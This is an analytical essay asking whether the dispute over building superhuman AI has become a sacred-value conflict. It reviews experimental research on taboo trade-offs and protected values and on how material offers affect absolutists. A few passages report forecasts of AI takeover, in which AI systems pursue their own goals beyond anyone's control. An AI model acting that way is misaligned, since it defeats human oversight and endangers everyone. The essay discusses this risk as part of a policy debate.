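# Are Disputes over Building Superhuman AI Becoming Sacred-Value Conflicts?

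## What is a sacred value, and what is being fought over in AI?

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of material gain. Psychologists and anthropologists use the idea to explain why some disputes, such as those over land, worship or abortion, can't be resolved by the kind of offer that settles a wage dispute. In the 2020s, a new dispute has grown over whether anyone should build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people want that project stopped, while others want it finished quickly. If either side holds its position as a sacred value, the usual ways of reaching a compromise may work badly.

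### Values without a price

The most widely used definition of a sacred value comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mixing with ordinary values. Sacred values can be religious or secular. The paper's examples include fundamentalist faith, racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

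Selling a child is the clearest case. Most parents would find the offer monstrous, however high the price, and would think less of anyone who paused to consider it. Tetlock and colleagues explain this by constitutive incommensurability, the idea that "to compare is to destroy." On their account, some relationships consist partly in a refusal to put a price on them, so a parent who works out what the child would fetch has already failed as a parent.

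Holy sites work in much the same way. In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), the anthropologist Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod give the example of the Lakota Sioux, who have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills. The US government has claimed the land since 1877. The Lakota are poor and the money would change a great deal for them, but according to Atran and Axelrod, they say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. Jerusalem has a comparable standing in three religions.

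Tetlock classifies trade-offs by whether each side involves a sacred value. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, as when someone pays for a house or a lawyer. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and a material good, as when someone sells a vote for cash. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, and people find the choice painful but legitimate.

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people react differently to routine and taboo deals. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge five routine purchases and nine taboo ones, among them human body parts, votes and adoption rights for orphans. On a seven-point index of moral outrage, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were the exception, showing hardly any annoyance at the taboo deals and thinking that auctioning adoption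 rights was a good idea, while Marxist students took offence even at many routine purchases. The sample had only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists, so the exact differences between groups deserve little weight. The pattern still matters when looking for sacred values in a new dispute, because a deal that is taboo to one group may be an ordinary transaction to another.

Their next experiment compared taboo with tragic choices. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on Johnny's transplant or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had only one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Tetlock and colleagues also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The average outrage, again on a scale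 from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| Robert's choice | What he picked | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo (a boy's life or $1 million) | Other hospital needs | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Taboo (a boy's life or $1 million) | Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Tragic (one liver, two boys) | The other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Tragic (one liver, two boys) | Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

The second row is surprising because Robert saved the child in both cases, yet he drew more than twice the outrage when he had to think about it. When the choice was tragic, the effect reversed, and readers thought better of him if he agonised. Those who had read a taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. Reading about a taboo trade seems to make people want to reaffirm the value at stake,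 which suggests that a badly judged offer could lead some to volunteer for the other side.

Refusing to trade off a value can also make decisions easier. Trade-offs are often the hardest part of a decision, and the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, thinks that much of the power of sacred values comes from removing trade-offs. For example, people who do not drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. Experimental work by Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, fits this account. They found that difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns across routine, taboo and tragic choices, so a choice can be upsetting without being hard.

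Many economists and policymakers doubt that values of this kind exist in the strict sense. Nobody can spend every hour and every dollar on one cause, they argue, so everyone makes trade-offs. On this view, supposedly absolute values are only pseudo-sacred, because people do trade them when the stakes or the wording change. Atran and Axelrod reply that one can always redescribe a refusal as holding out for something better, such as eternal glory, but that doing so predicts nothing. That seems right about explanations people make up after the fact, but it doesn't tell us how many people who call a value absolute would refuse a serious offer. Tetlock's own later work also gives the doubters some support. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has recast it as routine or tragic. If Robert could say that the $1 million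 would pay for other children's operations, his choice would be different and more forgivable.

### What superhuman AI is, and how near

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The chatbots and coding agents now on sale outperform the best humans at only some tasks.

People in the dispute use the word "superintelligence" differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition, uses it for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition above. US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar set a lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they unveiled in September 2026. Their summary of the bill applies the term to any AI that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also to any AI able to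 plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the bill, a company could break the law well before it built anything better than the best humans at nearly everything. President Donald Trump has broadened the term further. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order that directs the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so federal documents may now use the phrase for AI as ordinary as a spam filter.

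Several leading researchers think superhuman AI could be close. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said there that superintelligence is closer than expected, according to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

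A forecast of takeover assumes systems strong enough to overpower governments, though it doesn't exactly give a date for superhuman AI. Such forecasts are also hard to dismiss as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Company leaders were the main group that expected faster progress than occurred, and they overestimated it only slightly.

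### What there is to bargain over

Much of the public argument sounds like one yes-or-no question. There are at least six things that people could negotiate.

The most basic question is whether to build superhuman AI at all, and Sanders and Casar would permanently prohibit it. Another question is what conditions must be met first. The petition's signers want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." Speed is a separate question, since someone can want superhuman AI and still want it developed more slowly. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

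AI companies have already made a deal of sorts on outside inspection. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding". According to Basu, it formalises self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

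The parties could also bargain over who shares the gains, or over who decides. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, to be financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In September Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council to help set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. At the same meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

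Some of these issues are easier to divide than others. A tax can be 5% or 50% and a pause can last six months or six years, so negotiators can settle on something in between. Whether to build superhuman AI at all looks indivisible, although agreeing not to build it until certain conditions are met would be a partial compromise.

### Who the parties are

Campaigners for a ban think superhuman AI could end humanity, so they want governments to prohibit it. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites experts who rank the danger with nuclear war. Campaigners for a conditional pause would lift a prohibition once developers had met stated tests. The petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, takes this second position. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

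The AI companies are trying to build superhuman AI while warning about its dangers. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Advocates of acceleration, including Trump and his adviser David Sacks, want to press ahead and largely leave the companies to police themselves. Governments disagree about regulation. Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council that he wants a single set of global standards, and his French counterpart also called for international regulation, while the United States told its allies not to constrain the technology.

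Churches and other religious bodies have joined the dispute, often alongside secular allies. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, along with trade unions and the protest group Pause AI. People who live near data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have more local concerns. Cappelletti cites a national poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. Respondents also expressed concern about the local effects of data centres.

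These camps overlap. Employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the current path most likely ends in "existential catastrophe". People who say they are against AI may also object to different things. A resident may fight a data centre but use a chatbot every day, while an illustrator may refuse to use AI products but have no opinion about superhuman AI. Evidence that one of these objections is absolute is therefore little evidence that the others are.

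### The puzzle

If the positions in this dispute are preferences, even very strong ones, ordinary bargaining should work. Residents could get lower electricity bills, the public a share of the profits, and the companies a firm timetable in return for inspections. With enough compensation, most opposition would end.

If the positions are sacred, the same offers could do harm. Atran and Axelrod drew on surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, who had a real stake in the conflict they were asked about, unlike Tetlock's readers, who considered an imaginary hospital. They concluded that offering material benefits in exchange for a sacred value makes settlement more difficult because people take the offer as an insult, whereas a symbolic concession such as an apology can make a deal possible. By that logic, offering a wealth-fund dividend might reduce the support it was meant to increase.

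In the dispute over superhuman AI, unlike the one over the Black Hills, people can look absolutist without holding anything sacred. Someone who expects an AI takeover to kill most people will turn down the dividend for the same reason they would turn down money to board a plane with a failing engine. The money would be no use to them if they died. Similarly, someone who believes a slowdown would hand the future to China may reject one because of the outcome they expect.

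The same proposal could also be described as different kinds of trade-off. Weighing company profits against human survival sounds like a taboo trade-off. Weighing the patients a faster AI might cure against the risk of losing control of it is closer to a tragic one, and weighing the cost of a safety audit against an earlier product launch is routine.

So even a loud refusal is not enough to show that a value is sacred. Better tests are whether people keep their position after accepting that the harm or benefit they expect will not happen, whether adding money to a proposal makes them angrier, and whether they still refuse when refusing means losing something they value. These tests have their own difficulties, but they can distinguish a sacred value from a belief about risk, which should change with evidence about safety, and from a preference, which should change with what people stand to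 gain or lose. The results may differ between parties, and between issues for the same party. The dispute as a whole would count as a sacred-value conflict, rather than a hard bargain involving some absolutists, only if sacred positions were common among the people who could block a deal.

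## How can a sacred value be told apart from a strong preference?

Researchers have mostly looked for sacred values by asking people whether any benefit would be enough to justify an action they oppose, whether the size of the harm matters, how angry a proposed trade makes them, and whether they see their opinion as a matter of right and wrong. The responses tend to correlate, but someone who simply expects a catastrophe can give many of the same answers.

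### Refusing every trade

Decision researchers usually call sacred values "protected values." Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that these values come from rules about action, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. In one question, they asked respondents about buying the last share of a special stock offer in a company that does something the respondent objects to. Someone else will buy the share if the respondent doesn't, and the purchase won't affect the price. A person who thinks only about consequences should see little wrong with buying it.

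In 1996, Lim and Baron gave a questionnaire based on the theory to students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. It covered 20 actions, such as logging untouched forests and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, the students chose between "I do not oppose this", "This should not be allowed unless the benefits are great enough" and "This should not be allowed under any circumstances." Lim and Baron treated the last answer as the mark of a protected value, and students gave it 54.5% of the time. The students then responded to statements about each action.

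| Statement (shortened) | Not opposed | Opposed unless benefits are great | Opposed under any circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 43% agree | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company that does this | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| People have an obligation to try to stop this | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| People who say this is needed are serving their own interests | 60% | 60% | 85% |
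| This issue makes me angry (average, 1 to 7) | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

Strength of feeling can't explain the first row. Students who merely opposed an action were the most likely to say that doing more of it was worse, while absolutists were the least likely, as though a single instance already broke the rule. *What's bad is easy* gives a starker example, in which one abortion is judged as bad as 100.

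However, respondents lose nothing by ticking "under any circumstances". Of the American students, 62% gave that answer about spending more on a son's education than on a daughter's, but presumably many would make an exception if the son were blind and needed a special school. Bluffing doesn't seem to be the main reason for such answers. Absolutists were slightly more willing than other opponents to excuse exaggeration in public debate (50% against 43%), but they were less willing for nine of the 20 actions.

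Insensitivity to quantity also depends on how researchers ask. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates a set of problems. In one, a dam threatened 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but wipe out some other species downstream. Half the students had to name the largest loss they would accept. Those with protected values named smaller numbers than the rest, which looks like indifference to the total saved. The other half answered yes or no to a series of specific losses, from 2 species up to 18. In that format, the students with protected values accepted larger losses than the rest, so they looked more sensitive to quantity. Bartels and Medin suggest that the series of questions leads people to assume some trade is appropriate. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may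 refuse to sell it at any price but will want the best price after deciding to sell.

The quantity question is nearly useless for superhuman AI. If one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, even someone who cares only about consequences would say that ten would be no worse.

Some researchers try to identify sacred values by asking people their price for violating them. Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, tried out a scale of this kind on 23 Italian students, asking how much money they would want to do things such as "kick a dog in the head, hard". The students pointed out that many of the acts were crimes or cruel. Refusing to commit a crime for money is weak evidence of which values a person holds sacred, and a campaigner who thinks building superhuman AI endangers everyone's life may see a cash offer as much like being paid to commit a crime.

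### Outrage at the offer

Tetlock and colleagues measured how people react to someone else's trade. In the study of political activists, participants rated anyone willing to permit a deal on scales from "very compassionate" to "very cruel" and from "completely crazy" to "completely sane". They also rated their own anger and whether they would want to end a conversation about the subject. In the hospital study, participants judged whether Robert should lose his job and whether they "would end the friendship over this issue". People who answered harshly on one scale tended to do so on others, so Tetlock and colleagues could combine several scales into an index of outrage.

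Questions like these can detect a value that people defend in public but might trade away in private. Such a value matters in politics because a leader who accepts a taboo deal has to face supporters afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues caution that a community's declared position is only an expressed preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict.

People also get angry at offers for ordinary reasons. A homeowner may be furious at an offer of half what the house is worth, and someone who distrusts AI companies may see any offer from them as a trick. Raising the offer can help distinguish ordinary anger from the defense of a sacred value. The homeowner should calm down as the offer improves, while someone defending a sacred value may get angrier, as absolutists did in the Israeli-Palestinian experiments.

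Researchers also need to know what each group would count as an offence. The libertarians who barely minded a market in body parts did express outrage in their written comments, but they directed it at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation. Supporters of rapid AI development might therefore seem calm in a survey that listed only cash-for-safety deals. A better test would be a deal in which they are paid to accept a government's right to forbid research.

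### Moral conviction and self-sacrifice

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study moral conviction, the sense that an attitude is a matter of right and wrong. In a five-item version of the measure, people rate, from "not at all" to "extremely", how much their position is based on "strong personal principles" and how closely it connects to their "core moral beliefs and convictions". These questions concern where an opinion comes from and don't establish what would change it, so a person could answer "extremely" to all five and still accept a compromise that saved more lives.

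High scores still matter to negotiators. Di Battista and colleagues cite research that found people with strong moral convictions on an issue trusted the authorities handling it less and were worse at devising procedures for settling it.

*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared sacred values and moral conviction with identity fusion, in which a cause becomes part of a person's sense of self. It reported six studies with 1,272 participants, three on gun rights and three on abortion. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements measuring sacred values, such as "My position on gun control is non-negotiable," and fusion, such as "I am one with my position on gun control." Martel and colleagues then tested which answers best predicted agreement with statements such as "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on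 gun control."

Taken alone, sacred values predicted willingness to fight and die in five of the six studies. When Martel and colleagues analyzed sacred values, moral conviction and identity fusion together, sacred values and moral conviction each added significant predictive power in only one study. Identity fusion was the strongest predictor in every study, although it narrowly missed statistical significance in one. People who scored high on sacred values also tended to score high on moral conviction, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72. In the Spanish study, the questions for the two didn't separate into distinct clusters.

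So a refusal to trade is a poor guide to who might turn to extreme action, at least on these two issues. Martel and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people are bad at predicting whether they would accept a trade, and that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, which their surveys didn't emphasise. Respondents were also only stating intentions that they were unlikely to have to act on. The result matters less for whether a deal is possible, because someone can refuse every offer without wanting to die for the cause, and a single senator who refuses every offer can block a bill.

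### Do absolutists mean it?

The main evidence that many of these values are only pseudo-sacred comes from Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They suspected that people call something unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" without looking for exceptions, much as they might agree that all apples are red, so they asked people to look for exceptions.

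In one experiment, 63 people judged eight harms, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and then some had to write down a benefit that would make each harm acceptable. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the harms for which people had to do this, and stayed the same on the others. The effect was weaker in two other studies. In interviews with 50 students, absolutists could name a sufficient benefit about half the time, but they withdrew only around 10% of their absolute answers. In a third experiment, the overall share barely moved, from 57% to 54%. Asking people to imagine extreme cases therefore leads some absolutists to change their answers, but most keep them, a few even after writing down an exception that contradicts them.

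Absolutists were more flexible when their values conflicted. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When participants had declared both programmes protected, they saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one to spare the other in two-thirds of cases. They were also more likely to insist that "choices like this can always be avoided" than when the programmes were ordinary (23% against 12%).

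In the experiment most relevant to AI, 49 people played a US regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might do good, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and might do harm, such as driving a wild plant extinct or killing one in every million people who ate it. Baron and Leshner varied the probability of each. They counted participants as having a protected value if they said, for instance, that the wheat was acceptable "only if there is no harm." The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

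| Probability of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

The right-hand column rises steeply as the danger shrinks. If people really refused all risk of such harm, it would be zero throughout. People may still be following their rule but treating one in 10 million as zero, so in a further experiment Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Both mattered about as much for protected values as for ordinary ones. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held." That slightly overstates the result, since in more than half of the protected cases people still rejected a guaranteed benefit when the chance of harm was one in 10 million.

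Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, replied that the claim of pseudo-sacredness rests on experiments in which mostly North American undergraduates judged unrealistic cases. A student in Philadelphia with no stake in a rainforest can call it priceless and then take that back without losing anything. Ginges and colleagues instead surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about land, Jerusalem and the right of return. All the participants opposed compromise. To identify the absolutists among them, the researchers asked whether giving up the thing at issue could ever be permissible, however great the benefit to their people. 46% of the settlers and more than 80% of the refugees said it never could.

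The reply is partly convincing. Settlers who gave the absolute answer reacted to offers in the opposite way from settlers who were only strongly opposed, so the answer marked a real difference between them. But the peace deals were hypothetical too, and unlike Baron and Leshner, Ginges and colleagues didn't ask anyone to search for exceptions. Some absolutist settlers might have found one if asked. In a new dispute like the one over superhuman AI, where many people have thought about it for only a few minutes, it seems safer to treat an absolute answer as a reason to ask more questions.

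### When refusing is only arithmetic

Suppose someone reasons entirely by costs and benefits. She values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Human extinction would then be a loss of $80,000 trillion. She also believes that building superhuman AI would add a 10% risk of extinction. To find the compensation she needs, she multiplies the loss by the risk:

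10% × 8 billion people × $10 million = $8,000 trillion

That is about seventy times the world's annual output, and some 4,000 times the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic has told investors it could reach. She will turn down any offer a company or government could make. On a survey she may well tick "no matter how great the benefits", because no benefit she can picture comes close to that sum. But she is not protecting a sacred value, and the sum she would accept falls as her estimate of the risk falls.

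| Added risk of extinction | Compensation needed | Per person alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,000 trillion | $1 million |
| 1% | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $100 |

If she believed the risk was one in 100,000, the AI industry could conceivably pay her. So whether an opponent of superhuman AI refuses money matters much less than whether they change their position when their estimate of the risk changes.

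If extinction counted as an infinite loss, the price would be the same whether the risk was 10%, one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. But nobody acts as if life had infinite value. Baron and Leshner point out that a person who did would never cross a street to collect $1,000. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is even a coherent idea. It is probably better to think of a sacred value as a rule, as Baron and Spranca do. A person might hold that nobody may build a mind greater than a human one, and that rule would stand even if the risk fell to zero.

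The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and few people would accept $1 million for a one-in-ten chance of dying. The table also leaves out future generations. If our cost-benefit reasoner thought their loss a thousand times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, she would want $800 trillion even at one in 100,000, and she would still look immovable. Researchers would have to greatly reduce the risk she believes in, or measure small shifts in her support, before concluding that the risk made no difference to her.

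Changing what people believe is also hard. Baron and Leshner told their wheat regulators to assume that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. Even so, in 16% of cases people answered that "we could never be certain", so it was best never to allow the wheat. An opponent of superhuman AI who hears that the risk is now one in 100,000 may likewise reject the number, and researchers who didn't check would mistake disbelief for a sacred value. People's beliefs about the risk might also follow from their values. In Lim and Baron's survey, absolutists were much more likely than other opponents to attribute the other side's arguments to self-interest, and someone who does that can dismiss each new safety result as company propaganda. The strongest evidence would come from people who accept the new figure, say so, and then keep or change their position.

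A person who refuses any delay can be doing the same kind of arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year. If he expects superhuman AI to bring medicines that would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths, a loss of $60 trillion at the same $10 million each. That is around half of world output, and nobody could compensate him for it. One test is to ask whether he would still object if narrower AI could find the same cures, or if clinical trials would hold up the new drugs for a decade anyway. If he would then accept the delay, his objection was based on the lives lost. If he accepts these premises and still refuses any delay, his real objection may be to anyone having the power to stop research. That would fit the pattern Baron and Leshner describe, in which protected values tend to forbid acts, such as imposing a ban, more than failures to act.

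If both people are counting lives, they could bargain. Six million lives is 0.075% of 8 billion, so both should consider a year's delay worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. They may still have a bitter factual disagreement about whether a delay would cut the risk that much.

### Four signs

A person without a sacred value can show any one of the signs below, for the reason given in the last column. Together, the signs are much stronger evidence of a sacred value.

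| Sign | How to look for it | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all trade-offs | Ask whether any benefit, however great, would be enough | Someone who expects a disaster too large to compensate |
| Ignores changed facts | Get the person to accept a much lower risk or a much smaller benefit, then ask again | Someone who privately doesn't believe the new figure |
| Is angered by offers | Add money to a proposal and see whether anger rises | Someone who distrusts whoever is offering |
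| Will trade only against another sacred value | Offer a choice between two things the person holds sacred, having seen them refuse money for either | Someone who counts only lives, and so will trade lives for lives |

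## Do material offers make conflicts over sacred values worse?

Material offers probably can make these conflicts worse among absolutists, people who say that no benefit would ever be enough. The best-known evidence comes from surveys in the West Bank and Gaza, where adding money to a peace deal made absolutists angrier but made other opponents less opposed. Nearly all the studies reporting this effect come from one network of researchers. A separate team has since found dozens of deals that both Israelis and Palestinians would, on average, prefer to the status quo.

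### Money or a symbolic concession

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, chosen because they could wreck a peace agreement. A Palestinian state would force many settlers out of their homes. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers and more than 80% of the refugees. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel.

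The researchers wrote three versions of each peace deal and randomly gave each person one. The bare version for settlers began "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria", using the biblical name for the West Bank. Other settlers read the same deal with either a material benefit or a symbolic concession added. The table shows one deal for each group, and each deal would result in two states.

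| Group | Bare deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the US to Israel, for 100 years | Palestinians drop their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family, for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
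| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | $1 billion a year from the US and EU to Palestine, for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The surveys also covered deals about recognising the other side's historic claims. In the versions given to settlers and refugees, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. For instance, Israel would take in no refugees even under the settlers' basic deal, so a Palestinian promise to drop the claim to return wouldn't change where anyone lived.

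Settlers and students who opposed compromise but were not absolutists felt less anger and disgust at the deal when it included a material benefit, and they were less supportive of violent opposition to it. Absolutists felt more anger and disgust when the benefit was added, and were more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic concession, by contrast, reduced absolutists' outrage in all three groups.

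Adding a symbolic concession to the deal also made the most extreme reactions less likely. Among absolutist students, it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.52. Among absolutist settlers, it multiplied the odds of intense support for violence by 0.25, and among absolutist refugees, it multiplied the odds of feeling "joy" at news of a suicide attack by 0.52. For example, if 20% of people would have reacted intensely to the bare deal (odds of one to four), a factor of 0.52 would lower that to about 11%, and a factor of 0.25 to about 6%.

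The concessions did not make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal peacefully, so a belief that the other side would keep its word doesn't seem to explain why people welcomed them.

Leaders gave similar answers when Atran and Axelrod interviewed them in 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added a large sum in American aid, he answered, "we do not sell ourselves for any amount." An apology was important to him, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. So he wanted to discuss material losses, but only after an apology. A politician has obvious reasons to talk like this to visiting researchers, so the interview illustrates the surveys more than it confirms them.

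### How far can the surveys be trusted?

The statistical evidence for the effect of material offers is fairly strong. Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the offers had no effect. For the effect of material benefits on settlers and students, the p-value was at most 0.0065. Doubling it gives 0.013, which is still low. The evidence that symbolic concessions affected settlers' support for violence is much weaker, because the p-value was 0.06 even before doubling. The factor of 0.25 concerns the same outcome but is based only on the most intense supporters, so it depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

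A bigger worry is that every deal in the surveys was hypothetical, and nobody had to act on their answers. The measure of support for violence was also based partly on people's estimates of how much of their own community would back violent resistance, and an angry person may well overestimate how many others are angry.

People might also have resented the source of the money. A Palestinian student could see $1,000 a year from Israel as an enemy's bribe, whatever the student thinks of Jerusalem. But the settlers' money came from the United States, Israel's closest ally, and absolutist settlers still reacted badly. The offer might also have seemed too small. Israel had about 7 million people, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 each, and it was less than half the aid the US was already giving. But other settlers softened when they read about the same sum, so it can't have been insulting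 to everyone.

In the earlier surveys, researchers identified people with sacred values by a single question about refusing all benefits, which Martel and colleagues note is common practice in this field. The question did not separate people equally well on every issue. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran mention in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that material offers for the right of return backfired even among Palestinians who did not call it sacred. Either the question misses some people who hold a value sacred, or material offers can also offend people who don't.

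### Does a larger sum offend more?

Atran's *What Sustains Wars* (2025) is the most recent full statement of the sacred-value view. Atran argues that people become "devoted actors" when they hold a value sacred and feel fused with a group that shares it, and are then hard to buy off or deter. He writes that in the Israeli and Palestinian surveys, disgust grew with the size of the monetary incentive.

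The 2007 experiments can't establish whether the size of an offer matters, because they tested each deal with and without a material benefit but never tested the same deal with two different sums. (Atran gives the refugees' offer as $10 billion a year, but the figure in the original article is $1 billion.) A negotiator should leave money out if any mention of it offends, but a small payment might be safe if only large sums do.

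*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2005 survey in which researchers asked a representative sample of Palestinians whether a dead suicide bomber's family should receive compensation. For each respondent, the researchers randomly chose whether the family in the scenario requested 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars (about $14,000 to $1.4 million). People generally found compensation unacceptable, and the larger the request, the less acceptable they found it.

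Atran and Axelrod report that people in follow-up interviews would accept a minimal payment for the loss of a wage earner or of a house that Israel had demolished in retaliation. A large payment disgusted them because it would suggest that the bomber had died for money. Atran and Axelrod describe the respondents as families and supporters of bombers, while the 2011 article describes a sample of the general population, so it isn't quite clear who was disgusted.

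The interviews fit the idea of a sacred value, but the survey result has a more ordinary explanation. Respondents were judging a claim on their own society's money, and most people find a claim for $1.4 million harder to accept than one for $14,000. The pattern also held among Palestinians who thought suicide attacks were wrong, and they presumably had less reason to protect a martyr's honour. The survey would be better evidence if people had been more willing to see a stranger's family receive a large sum for an ordinary death, but the researchers don't report such a comparison.

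Atran's interviews suggest that the purpose of a payment matters at least as much as its size. He reports that Hamas leaders were open to financial compensation for refugees as *diya*, the traditional "blood payment" to victims or their heirs, if it came with an apology and a token return of refugees. The same leaders angrily refused aid offered in exchange for giving up the right of return.

### A technology as a sacred value

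Unlike Jerusalem and the right of return, superhuman AI has almost no history. Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because its technology is recent and the people who hold the programme sacred want it built.

The first study, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), surveyed just 75 Iranians, online and in English. Only eight said that Iran should not give up its nuclear programme however great the benefits. Some participants read about a deal in which Iran would end the programme and the US would drastically cut military aid to Israel, while others read about the same deal with $40 billion from the EU added. Of those eight, the ones who read about the money predicted much more public anger than the ones who did not.

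Dehghani and colleagues argue that their result should be taken seriously even though it rests on eight people, because a small sample yields a significant result only when the effect is large. The effect in the sample does have to be large, but the true effect is usually smaller, because small samples also produce large differences by chance and people mostly hear about studies with striking results.

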